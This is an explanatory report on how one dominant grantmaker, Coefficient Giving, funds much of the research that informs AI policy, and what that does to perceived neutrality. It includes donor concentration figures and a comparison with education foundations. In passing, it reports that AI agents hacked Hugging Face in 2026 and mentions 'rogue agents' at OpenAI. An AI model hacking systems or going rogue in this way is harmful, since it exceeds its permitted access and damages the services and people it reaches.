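# Concentrated philanthropic funding and trust in AI policy information

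## What counts as a neutral source on AI policy

Artificial intelligence (AI) policy is the laws, standards and public spending that governments use to try to steer the technology. The people who write those rules, and the journalists who report on them, get much of their information from outside government. It comes from think tanks (organisations that produce policy research and advice), university centres, fellowship programmes, groups that test AI models, specialist newsrooms and the AI companies. Somebody pays for each of these. A large part of the money for work on severe risks from AI comes from one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

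Arguments about philanthropic funding tend to confuse whether it makes a source less accurate with whether it makes the source look less neutral. The two questions can have different answers, and evidence on one is often little help in answering the other.

### Why Congress and the press rely on outsiders

Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, says congressional staff often tell him, "Hey, my boss wants to do something on AI." They often have no further instructions, he says in the news outlet Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Congress has lost many of the people who might have helped them. Its committees have lost a third of their staff since 1994, and the agencies that do research and audits for it have lost 39 percent, according to the R Street Institute's *Republicans' cognitive dissonance about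 Congress*. In a 2016 survey, taken six years before ChatGPT launched and cited by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, 81 percent of senior congressional staff called access to nonpartisan expertise "very important", and 24 percent were very satisfied with the access they had.

Congress once had its own technologists in the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created by statute in 1972 and stopped funding in 1995, when a new Republican majority under Speaker Newt Gingrich was shrinking the government. OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Its founders designed it to look neutral as well as to be competent. The voting members of its board were six senators and six representatives, half from each party, and OTA's assessments set out options without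 recommending one.

The House committee that closed OTA said that existing agencies could take over its essential work and that Congress could turn to universities, private institutions and the National Academy of Sciences for the rest, which is roughly what happened. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in 2006 that members of Congress have to suspect anyone writing an outside report of having an undisclosed agenda. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, set up a technology assessment team in 2019 that has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing". On 29 October 2026 a bipartisan group of House members introduced a bill to create a full successor to OTA, which Rep. Don Beyer's office announced in *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten,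 Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026).

More staff would not change the fact that companies hold most of the knowledge. Companies now make more than 90 percent of notable AI models, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported from Stanford University's annual AI Index, and they released 80 of the 95 most notable models of 2025 without the training code. The leading developers have also stopped reporting how many parameters (the adjustable numbers that set a model's size) their models have, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the result as an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may write useless or harmful rules if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait for better evidence.

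Reporters face the same problem, usually with less time. Moran (2026), of the watchdog group Revolving Door Project, writes in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* that an advertising market dominated by Google and Meta has gutted local newsrooms, and that technology billionaires now own several national outlets. The article is an opinion piece critical of large technology companies, but it reports the striking figure that six of the largest together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress.

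### The kinds of source and who pays them

Company policy teams are the simplest case, because everyone knows the company pays them out of its revenue. They brief congressional staff, answer reporters and lobby. According to Transformer, Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, Google $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI a combined $6 million, though Meta's and Google's totals also cover many issues besides AI. These teams often know more about the subject than anyone else in the discussion. Hammond gives the example of Nvidia, which has many chip experts but also sells the chips whose export Congress wants to regulate.

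Think tanks are funded mostly by gifts from foundations, companies and rich individuals, though a few, such as RAND, also rely on government contracts. University centres receive gifts too, along with research grants and university salaries. One at Stanford runs a yearly boot camp for congressional staff. Fellowship programmes such as Horizon and TechCongress put people with technical training into congressional offices, and private donors rather than taxpayers cover much of the cost.

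Third-party evaluators are organisations outside an AI company that test its models or review its safety claims. They depend on grants, fees from the companies, or both. A few have staff working inside a company with nearly the same access as employees. Specialist newsrooms sell subscriptions and advertising, and some also take grants.

Taxpayers still fund some expertise within Congress. The best-known source is the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions and writes background reports. Its statute guarantees it complete research independence, as committee chairman Bryan Steil noted in the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*.

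One donor can fund several of the sources a lawmaker consults. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen list the work that Coefficient values, including model evaluations, think tanks, academic centres, fellowships and journalism. Coefficient has funded some of this work. A lawmaker might read a think tank's paper, ask a fellow to explain it, and check it against an evaluator's results, and all three organisations may have the same funder.

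### Expertise and trustworthiness

In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) described what became the classic experiment on how a source's reputation affects whether people believe the same text. Yale history students each read short articles on four questions disputed at the time, such as whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine, but the source named at the end of an article varied. Some students saw the submarine article attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94 percent of the class had rated trustworthy five days earlier. Others saw the identical text attributed to *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, which 1 percent had rated trustworthy.

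The students learned the facts equally well from trusted and distrusted sources, but were more likely to accept an article's position when they trusted the source. Hovland and Weiss found a net shift towards the article's position in 23 percent of cases when the source was trusted and in 7 percent when it was not. Students also judged the same text less fair, and its conclusion less justified, when it was attributed to a distrusted source. Their prior opinions mattered about as much as the source did, and those who already agreed with an article were far more likely to call its conclusion justified. Four weeks later the gap between trusted and distrusted sources had almost vanished, apparently because the students no longer connected the argument with its source.

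This study was small (61 students attended all three sessions), and it could not separate the effect of a source's knowledge from the effect of its apparent honesty. Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, differed from *Pravda* in both. Hovland and his Yale colleagues distinguished the two qualities in a 1953 book. They defined expertise as how far an audience thinks a source is able to make valid statements, and trustworthiness as how far the audience thinks the source intends to make them. Later research has largely converged on these two qualities, according to *Social web and Wikipedia* (2025), a review of work on credibility.

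Funding mostly affects whether people think a source is impartial, rather than whether they think it is knowledgeable. Few people doubt that Nvidia understands chips, for example. But people weigh knowledge and impartiality differently, so they can disagree about the same source. *The Effect of Top-Level Domains and Advertisements on Health Web Site Credibility* describes focus groups on medicines in which some people treated drug companies as the "official" source, while others preferred government agencies and universities because they thought them impartial.

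Impartiality may not fit neatly within trustworthiness. In *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015) asked 237 people to rate the author of an invented science blog on 18 pairs of opposite adjectives. The ratings fell into three groups: expertise, integrity (honest, sincere, fair) and benevolence (moral, responsible, considerate). The pair "impartial–partial" fit none of these groups, and the researchers dropped it. One discarded item from one survey is weak evidence, but it is a reason to measure perceived neutrality directly rather than infer it from a general rating of trust.

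### Accurate, independent, seen as neutral

This section distinguishes three properties of a source. A source is *accurate* if what it says is true. It is *independent* of its funder if it would reach the same conclusions even if the funder wanted different ones. Its *perceived neutrality* is the extent to which an audience believes that its conclusions do not depend on who pays it or on a cause it serves.

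In a hypothetical case, a Senate office wants to know what a licensing rule for large AI models would cost developers in its first year. The cost will turn out to be $40 million.

- An AI company's lobbyists say $40 million. Their employer told them to publish a high number, and this one happens to be right. The office throws the memo away.
- A think tank says $90 million. Its analyst picked her own method, would have printed whatever came out, and made an arithmetic slip. Her donor is a known opponent of the rule, so the office assumes that the donor ordered the number.
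- A university centre says $5 million. A sponsor whom the centre does not name had the assumptions rewritten until the figure fell. The senator quotes it at a hearing, because it comes from a university.

The lobbyists were only accurate, the analyst was only independent, and the university centre only looked neutral. Each property needs its own kind of evidence. Someone can test accuracy by comparing claims with outcomes or repeating the analysis. Evidence of independence comes from contracts and drafts, and from whether the source has ever published something its funder disliked. Evidence of perceived neutrality can come only from the audience, and a poll that finds distrust does not show that the source made errors.

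The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had no private donors and was run by both parties, yet its critics called it partisan. The sharpest fight was over its study of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against missiles. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA for giving Congress analysis independent of industry and lobbies, but in the same paper accused its staff of putting the goal of discrediting the missile shield ahead of balance. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms said OTA had long since lost any pretence of objectivity. Rush Holt, a physicist and former congressman, countered in 2016 that OTA could see the technology would not work as claimed, "so they said so". If Holt is right, OTA was accurate and independent and still lost its standing with one party. One scholar quoted by the Congressional Research Service warned that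 for such a body "bias or the appearance of bias can be devastating". Public funding does not guarantee that a source will be seen as neutral.

### Effective altruism, AI safety and Coefficient Giving

With AI, critics point to both a donor and a cause, effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. According to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Oxford academics coined the name in 2011, and the movement drew on utilitarian philosophy, efforts to make charity more efficient and worries about the long-run future of civilisation. It became an early backer of work on AI risk. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, still endorses the goal but told Smith (2026) that the label carries "a lot of baggage" (*Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

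AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems, such as help with building biological weapons or the loss of human control over the systems. One of its first organisations, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, began in 2000 to speed up the arrival of human-level AI and turned to the dangers around 2005. A small group of private donors sustained the early field. Campos and Schiff distinguish AI safety from AI ethics, a larger and more academic field concerned with matters such as discrimination, transparency and concentrated power, though the two overlap. Some critics regard the extreme risks as speculative, and others complain that the people who study them think too much alike. Many people now work on AI safety without being effective altruists, but opponents often treat the two as one because of their shared origin.

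Coefficient Giving has had four names, and older grant records and disclosures use the earlier ones. It began in 2011, when Moskovitz and Tuna asked GiveWell, a group that rates charities, for advice while setting up their foundation, Good Ventures. The two organisations called their joint project GiveWell Labs. In 2014 it became the Open Philanthropy Project, and GiveWell explained that "open" meant both open to any cause and open about its work. It separated from GiveWell in June 2017, shortened its name to Open Philanthropy in late 2019 and became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* describes it as working mainly as "outsourced staff" for Good Ventures for most of that time. Good Ventures still pays for most of the grants it recommends. Coefficient Giving has supported AI safety since 2015.

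The question of who pays became more pressing in the autumn of 2026. In July, AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Redwood Research, which Coefficient helped to start and still funds, was one of the two main groups that OpenAI called in to analyse the breach. By September, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Smith described Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and a likely channel for their new wealth, while Berger insisted that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation."

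## Who pays for AI policy research and how concentrated the money is

When Berger denied that Coefficient was "the Anthropic Foundation", he was talking about money that donors have mostly not given yet. So far Moskovitz and Tuna have given away more than $5 billion through Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Smith puts Coefficient's giving since 2011 at $7 billion and reports that it is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026. Those sums cover every cause it supports, including global health and the welfare of farmed animals, so they reveal little about how large a funder it is in AI.

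### Coefficient's spending on AI

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding work", and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) puts the 2025 total for all causes at just over $1 billion, so AI received about a third of the money that year. Its share should be closer to half in 2026.

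The 2026 figures are not quite consistent. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) describes Coefficient's promise of $1 billion for global health. Together with the $1 billion for AI and more than $150 million for biosecurity, that makes over $2 billion, before any money for farmed animals. Either the estimate Berger gave Smith in late August was too low, or one of the figures includes money that Coefficient will pay over several years.

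The amounts funders promise in this field differ a good deal from the amounts they pay. Coefficient is giving Redwood Research more than $70 million over two years. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend). That is nearly as much as Coefficient committed to AI safety in all of 2024. Few people decide on such sums. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Coefficient approved $10 million for a mathematician's planned institute 12 days after first talking to him.

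Only part of this money pays for AI *policy* research, and nobody publishes that part separately. Coefficient mentions technical work and field-building but not policy when it describes its totals, so they may leave out some grants to think tanks. It is also hard to decide how much of a grant counts as policy funding. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* covers 37 grants made between 2015 and 2020 and sorts them by a staff member's guess at how much of each supported work on AI governance. The guess was more than 90 percent for 22 grants, less than 35 percent for 11, and in between for 4. One of those 4 was the $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, which could add anywhere from $10.5 million to $27 million to a count of governance funding.

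Press totals have the same problem. In an article on Coefficient's change of name in November 2025, The Chronicle of Philanthropy put the organisation's spending on AI safety at more than $580 million. Coefficient's own figures for 2024 and 2025 add up to $519 million, which would leave about $60 million for all the earlier years, and the OpenAI grant would account for half of that. The two totals almost certainly cover different things.

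### The other donors

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the other long-standing large donor to AI safety. He gives directly and through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes mostly his money. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, was an early grantee of Open Philanthropy but no longer needs its funding. Politico reported in 2024 that the institute had received about $660 million in cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, the creator of Ethereum.

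Longview Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund both pool donors' money and advise people who want to give. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published by Coefficient Giving, describes both as independent of Coefficient Giving. Schmidt Sciences, founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, also funds AI research. The British government committed £100 million in 2023 to the task force that became its AI Security Institute. Berger told Smith that such government institutes have struggled to keep staff.

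Other foundations prioritize harms that AI already causes. In October 2025, Humanity AI, a coalition led by the MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Network, pledged $500 million over five years. Its concerns include work, education and democracy. The pledge averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Tuna told the Chronicle that bias and lost jobs deserve attention, but Coefficient will still direct most of its AI money to what it regards as the biggest risks, such as a system that designs a new pathogen.

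Counting donors separately can make the field look more varied than it is, because some donors take the same advice. Coefficient advises more than 20 individuals who give significant amounts to AI safety. In 2025 it directed over $200 million across all causes from donors other than Good Ventures, more than double the year before. But Good Ventures does not fund every grant that Coefficient considers outstanding, and Coefficient has said that some conservative groups working on AI policy may be a poor fit for Good Ventures.

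### Weiss-Blatt's map and the concentration index

The best-known tally of this funding comes from a critic, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has spent years tracing the money behind what she calls the "AI doom" movement. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported her count of more than $1 billion from a small circle of donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Her October 2026 map, "Nearly $3 Billion", totals $2.879 billion, of which about $2.034 billion (71 percent) is from Coefficient.

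The map adds together grants already made, transfers between organisations, and commitments that she projects. Including transfers can count the same dollar twice, once when a donor pays a fund and again when the fund pays a charity. No researcher has yet received the projected money. The map is useful for showing who the main donors are, but its total is neither a record of past spending nor a forecast of future spending.

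Coefficient's own figures for its 2024 and 2025 commitments, plus the $1 billion it expects for 2026, add up to about $1.5 billion. Grants from before 2024 and policy grants missing from those totals could plausibly supply the other $500 million, so the $2.034 billion figure is believable as long as it includes all of 2026.

Economists use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to measure how far a few firms dominate a market, and it works equally well for donors. It is the sum of the squares of the shares, in percent:

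H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

H is 10,000 (100²) if one donor pays for everything and 100 if a hundred donors pay equal amounts. Because H squares each donor's share, a large share counts far more than several small ones, so the biggest donor usually determines the result. Under the US government's 2023 merger guidelines, a market with an H above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

Coefficient's 71 percent share alone adds about 5,000 to the index, the same score that two equal donors would produce. The index would stay near 5,000 if many small donors gave the other 29 percent, and would reach about 5,900 if a single donor gave all of it. The 2026 projection has a larger effect, since removing a full $1 billion from Coefficient's total on the map would cut its share to 55 percent and its contribution to about 3,000. That overcorrects, because Coefficient had already committed much of the money by October,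 but even then the index would be far above the merger threshold.

These totals depend heavily on what is counted. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, says a network centred on Coefficient has spent $5.9 billion and has another $37.8 billion "publicly pledged", according to a New York Post article quoted on bubbles.town. The first figure is twice Weiss-Blatt's and nearly as much as Coefficient has ever given to all causes. The second matches a March estimate in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, which calculated how much Anthropic's seven co-founders would give away if they donated 80 percent of their wealth and the company kept its February valuation. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, did not say the co-founders would give the money to AI safety, and it expected some Anthropic money to go to malaria charities.

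### One organisation's donors

Field-wide totals are estimates, but some organisations name their donors. One is Epoch AI, a research group that tracks how fast AI is advancing and whose data governments and newspapers often cite. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists gifts of $70,000 or more since 2022, with dates and, in nearly every case, amounts.

| Donor | Total listed | Share | Contribution to the index |
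|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $47.85 million | 95.6% | 9,136 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $0.65 million | 1.3% | 1.7 |
| Jaan Tallinn | $0.60 million | 1.2% | 1.4 |
| Five other donors | $0.97 million | 1.9% | 1.0 |
| **Total** | **$50.06 million** | **100%** | **9,140** |

An index of 9,140 is close to the maximum, and treating Tallinn and his fund as one donor would raise it by about three points. Epoch does not give the amount of a grant from Schmidt Sciences or its income from contracts with clients such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the European Union's AI Office and the British government. If this missing income came to $10 million, Coefficient's share would still be about 80 percent and the index at least 6,300.

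Nearly half of the money came in October 2026, when Epoch recorded $22.7 million from Coefficient. That is almost exactly a third of the $68 million that Coefficient says it has awarded Epoch over three years, so the payment looks like the first of three. If so, the other two would raise Coefficient's share of Epoch's funding to nearly 98 percent unless funding from other donors grows as quickly. Coefficient wrote in 2025 that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source, and Epoch is far from that.

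Epoch's donor list shows that it depends on Coefficient for almost all of its donated income. This is not evidence about Epoch's accuracy. Epoch doesn't lobby or recommend policies, and it says that before taking on a partner, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes.

### Why the answer depends on how one draws the field

For the same grantmaker, Coefficient, one method gives an index of 9,140 and another gives 5,000, and both are correct for what they measure. Much of the gap between rival claims about concentration comes from how broadly the field is defined. If a broader definition doubles the money counted, and all of the extra comes from other donors, Coefficient's share halves and its contribution to the index falls to a quarter. Weiss-Blatt's 5,000 would then become 1,250, and the field would no longer be highly concentrated by the merger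 standard.

Coefficient's own numbers imply a much lower share than the map does, at least for 2024. It estimated that philanthropy for reducing climate risk in 2023 ($9 billion to $15 billion) was about 20 times as large as philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety. Coefficient committed $168 million in 2024, or 22 to 37 percent, which would contribute only about 500 to 1,400 to the index. The estimate is crude, and the larger total may include work that the $168 million leaves out. It is also out of date, because Coefficient's commitments have since grown about sixfold and few other donors can have kept pace. Even so, Coefficient says in the same article that it and Good Ventures hold "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy, and it asks other donors to correct their blind spots.

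If the field includes everything that informs AI policy, it also covers company policy teams, government agencies, universities and general-interest newspapers, and Coefficient's share shrinks much further. Critics tend to define the field narrowly and defenders broadly. It makes more sense to define it by a question that a lawmaker has. If a Senate office asks whether AI agents could escape their developers' control, many of the specialists outside the companies will have Coefficient funding. If it asks how AI affects copyright or hiring, few of the outside specialists will, and the industry may well be the main funder.

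### Donors with a stake in AI companies

Several of the largest donors to AI safety also have wealth in the companies their grantees study. Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic and served as a nonvoting observer on its board. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) reported that he and Tuna had moved a $500 million stake in the company into a nonprofit vehicle, which will reinvest the returns. The stake is probably worth far more now. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times article from the day Anthropic went public, which said the investment should be worth billions. Moskovitz told the newspaper that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety". He has also said publicly that AI, including Anthropic, may be moving too fast for society to control.

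The public tax record does not show the current size of the Anthropic stake, so anyone trying to trace it has to rely mostly on what the donors choose to say. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* reproduces the main figures from the foundation's returns, which run only to June 2024 and do not list individual holdings. At that point the foundation had $7.94 billion in assets and had paid out $377 million over the year. Its charitable payments since 2014 add up to about $1.6 billion, far less than the $5 billion the couple have given away. Some of the difference is later giving, but much of it probably went through channels these returns do not cover.

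Because the shares are in a nonprofit, Moskovitz and Tuna should not profit from them personally. A conflict of interest remains, though, because the holding could still bias their judgment or give others good reason to suspect bias. If returns on the shares fund grants, the grant budget grows when Anthropic does well, and some of those grants may go to people who assess Anthropic or argue for rules that would slow it down. The donors' stated worries about the speed of AI development are an influence in the opposite direction, and outsiders can't tell which is stronger.

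Tallinn is in a similar position. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an article in a newsletter critical of these arrangements, he led Anthropic's first large funding round, worth $124 million, in 2021 and is an observer on its board. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Epoch invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, reasoning that gains would come when its work matters most.

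The companies also give money directly. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic said it would donate $200 million to support workers displaced by AI, starting with research into the problems that AI adoption creates.

### The money still to come

In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated that AI fortunes would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. The figure includes the assets of the OpenAI Foundation and the expected giving of Anthropic's founders and employees, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Ransohoff assumed that the owners would pay out 10 percent a year, or $37 billion a year. Berger rounded this to about $40 billion and described it as four or five Gates Foundations, but still less than a tenth of all American philanthropy.

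The estimate depends on company valuations, whether donors keep their promises and how fast they give. US law requires private foundations to pay out only about 5 percent of their assets a year, and at that rate $370 billion would yield $18.5 billion a year. Ransohoff noted that annual giving could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors gave faster, which would mean giving away about 13.5 percent of the doubled assets each year.

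Half of the forecast's main condition has now been met. Anthropic began trading on 19 November 2026 after the largest share offering ever, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (AP, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*) and raised $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The shares were priced at $83 in the offering. They closed at just over $97 on the first day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*) and at $88.91 on the second (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). OpenAI was still planning its own listing in early September.

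A listing raises cash for the company, but donors have to sell their shares before they can give away the proceeds. Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, reported that staff could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day. The founders have the most to give. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reported that Anthropic's filing shows each of the seven holding about 240 million shares. At the second day's closing price, each stake is worth about $21 billion, and 80 percent of the seven stakes combined is worth roughly $120 billion. Transformer made the same calculation in March and got $37.8 billion.

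Donors may not keep to these numbers. Some Anthropic staff have also signed the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give at least 10 percent of their income to effective charities, but it is not legally binding. David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give modestly at first, though he expected Anthropic's donors to follow through eventually. Many groups close to effective altruism had planned around money from FTX, which collapsed in 2022 and left its Future Fund unable to pay the grants it had promised. The comparison is unfair to Anthropic as far as fraud goes, because Anthropic sells a real product, but its share price can still fall.

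Only about 2.7 percent of the $37 billion in new money would match everything Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. The effect on concentration depends on who controls that money. In a simple model, Coefficient gives the field $1 billion a year, many small donors give a combined $415 million (the same proportions as Weiss-Blatt's map), and new donors add another $1 billion.

| Where the new $1 billion comes from | Coefficient's share | Index |
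|---|---|---|
| No new money arrives | 71% | 5,000 |
| Donors who give it through Coefficient | 83% | 6,900 |
| One other large foundation | 41% | 3,400 |
| Many donors who choose for themselves | 41% | 1,700 |

The second row is a real possibility. Coefficient invites donors giving more than $250,000 a year to use its advice, has reorganised its work into funds that outsiders can join, and is helping its grantees grow, partly to prepare for the new money. Transformer expects Longview and a few similar advisers, whose staff often share Coefficient's outlook, to benefit too. The OpenAI Foundation is already a candidate for the third row. It plans to spend at least $1 billion this year, though only part of that will go to AI safety. Berger says the foundation's causes overlap with Coefficient's, and the foundation has hired one of his senior colleagues to lead its work on AI and disease. The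 last row would require hundreds of newly rich engineers to research charities for themselves while working full time.

New donors will therefore probably spread the field's funding across more names, but control over it will spread less if many of them rely on the same few advisers. Its sources will become more concentrated, because most of the new donors' wealth will be shares in two companies. The Next Web argues that outside scrutiny of AI is becoming a "derivative" of AI valuations, so a crash would cut the budget for checking the companies just when the need for it was clearest. This is not yet accurate, since most of Coefficient's money so far came from Facebook wealth, but it could become so within a few years.

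People in the field already worry about how much its funding depends on the value of AI companies. In October, Chen asked colleagues how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 percent of their value within two years, and how exposed the field's funding would be (*Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, 2026). Chen suspects that both Tallinn and Moskovitz already have much of their wealth in AI. One colleague put the chance of such a loss above 10 percent. Another suggested that it might not matter much, because money for AI safety would be worth less if AI had stalled.

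## How a dominant funder can align its grantees without instructing them

Epoch AI gets nearly all of its donated income from Coefficient Giving but asks its partners for full editorial independence. A funder in Coefficient's position loses little by agreeing, because it already decides whom to fund and what they will work on, and it helps pay to train future applicants. Its grantees can come to agree with it and with each other even if each writes only what they believe.

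A donor and its grantees may agree because the money changed the grantees' minds, because the donor picked people who already agreed (a selection effect), or because everyone reached the right conclusion from the same evidence. A chart of who funds whom looks the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, a researcher needs something that varies, such as a grant that ends, a similar group with a different funder, or an outcome that proves somebody wrong.

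### Picking people who already agree

Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a study of how companies influence the US government. A former congressional staffer told them that industry can back people who already agree with it "rather than paying them to change their view". Other interviewees said this backing can include a seat on an advisory board, an endowed professorship, or money that frees an academic from teaching. The interviews were about companies, but foundations can do all of these things too.

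Suppose 100 analysts work on a licensing rule for AI, and 30 favour it while 70 oppose it. A donor who likes the rule gives secure jobs to 20 of the 30. Half of the others on each side then leave the field for lack of money, leaving 25 in favour and 35 against. Support has risen from 30 percent to 42 percent, though nobody has changed their mind. If four-fifths of the others leave instead, supporters become the majority, with 22 of the remaining 36 analysts. The result depends heavily on how many of the others can find money elsewhere, so a donor's share of the field's funding matters as well as the size of its grants.

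If a funder only selects grantees who already agree with it, their published views should be much the same before the first grant, during it and after it ends. If the money changes their views, those views should move towards the funder's once the payments begin. Anyone could check this for AI policy using old papers, blog posts and testimony. The existing studies of the field rely on interviews, documents and funding records, which cannot settle the question.

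Funders can reasonably reply that paying someone who agrees with you is not buying their opinion. An analyst who already worried about AI in 2010, when doing so helped nobody's career, did not adopt that view to get a grant in 2024. Cancer charities fund scientists who think cancer is worth studying, and few people would call those scientists corrupt. Campos and Schiff add that the early field had no university programmes or credentials to guide funders, so donors had to rely on their own judgment of individuals.

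The reply is convincing about each analyst's honesty, but much less so about what a reader should infer when ten of these analysts agree. Their agreement is evidence about the question if the donor chose them for their skill, but it mostly reflects the donor's own view if they were chosen for their conclusion. Donors probably select for both, because a grantmaker who believes that a risk is severe will tend to find people who share the belief more perceptive.

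### Teacher evaluation and the Gates and Broad foundations

A similar argument arose in American education policy a decade earlier. Under the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, teachers met the quality standard by holding a degree and an official certificate. After 2009, more than two-thirds of states changed how they evaluate teachers, and many began to judge them partly on their pupils' test scores. Sarah Reckhow and Megan Tompkins-Stange, who study education policy, asked what role the Gates and Broad foundations played in this change. They combined the foundations' tax documents, interviews with foundation officials and congressional testimony by experts the foundations funded, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Reforming the Education Debate*.

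In 2008 both foundations began to move money from local education groups to national advocacy organisations. Cody, a former Oakland teacher and longtime critic of the Gates Foundation, quotes the paper's main figures. Grants to local nonprofits fell by 59 percent after inflation, while national advocacy grants grew by 140 percent, to nearly $60 million in 2010. Groups with Gates funding supplied about 15 percent of the witnesses who testified to Congress on teacher quality in 2003, and nearly 60 percent by 2011. Some funded groups testified five or six times in 12 years. Many of the witnesses cited the same few reports, and critics of the new evaluation systems had no comparably coordinated case. One Gates informant described commissions, research and plenty of vetting, but said "you pretty much know what the report is going to say" before the process starts.

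The recipients included both the conservative American Enterprise Institute and the liberal Center for American Progress. A lawmaker who checked the witnesses for political balance would have found it, but would have missed that they shared a funder.

The purchase of testimony can explain at most part of the rise from 15 to 60 percent. When a foundation starts to fund many national groups, the number of funded witnesses goes up even if Congress invites the same people and they say what they always said. The Gates Foundation was also part of a wider trend. Reckhow and Snyder, in *The expanding role of philanthropy in education politics*, examined giving by the 15 largest education foundations in 2000, 2005 and 2010 and found growing support among them for national advocacy groups.

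The content of testimony is better evidence of alignment than the identity of the witnesses. Reckhow, Tompkins-Stange and Galey-Horn (2021), in *How the Political Economy of Knowledge Production Shapes Education Policy*, studied testimony from 2003 to 2015 and 60 interviews with people close to the debate. Witnesses from grant-funded groups were more likely than others to support the new evaluation policies. Whether witnesses mentioned specific research made no difference. The gap between funded and unfunded witnesses would appear whether funders chose groups that already agreed with them or persuaded the groups they funded.

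The foundations' timing makes their effect still harder to isolate. *Building Consensus* (Galey-Horn, Reckhow and colleagues, 2019) mapped 200 congressional hearings by linking speakers who backed the same policies. It found signs that "idea brokers", people or groups that join related proposals into one agenda, were more likely to introduce new ideas between 2007 and 2009, when control of Congress and the presidency changed hands. The Obama administration then offered states $4.35 billion in competitive grants through Race to the Top, which encouraged them to link pupils' results to individual teachers, so states had a strong reason to change with or without the foundations. But the foundations worked closely with the Education Department, so the two causes overlapped. Reckhow, in *More than Patrons*, credits the rapid changes in the states to that alignment.

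Bleiberg and Brunner found that the evaluation reforms had, on average, almost no effect on pupils. Their estimates rule out a gain of even 0.015 standard deviations in achievement, or of one percentage point in high school graduation. They suggest that political opposition and a shortage of capacity, among other things, may have undercut the reforms. The idea might therefore have worked under better conditions, but Congress was considering it for schools as they were. A lawmaker who took the witnesses' agreement as a sign that the reforms would help pupils drew the wrong conclusion.

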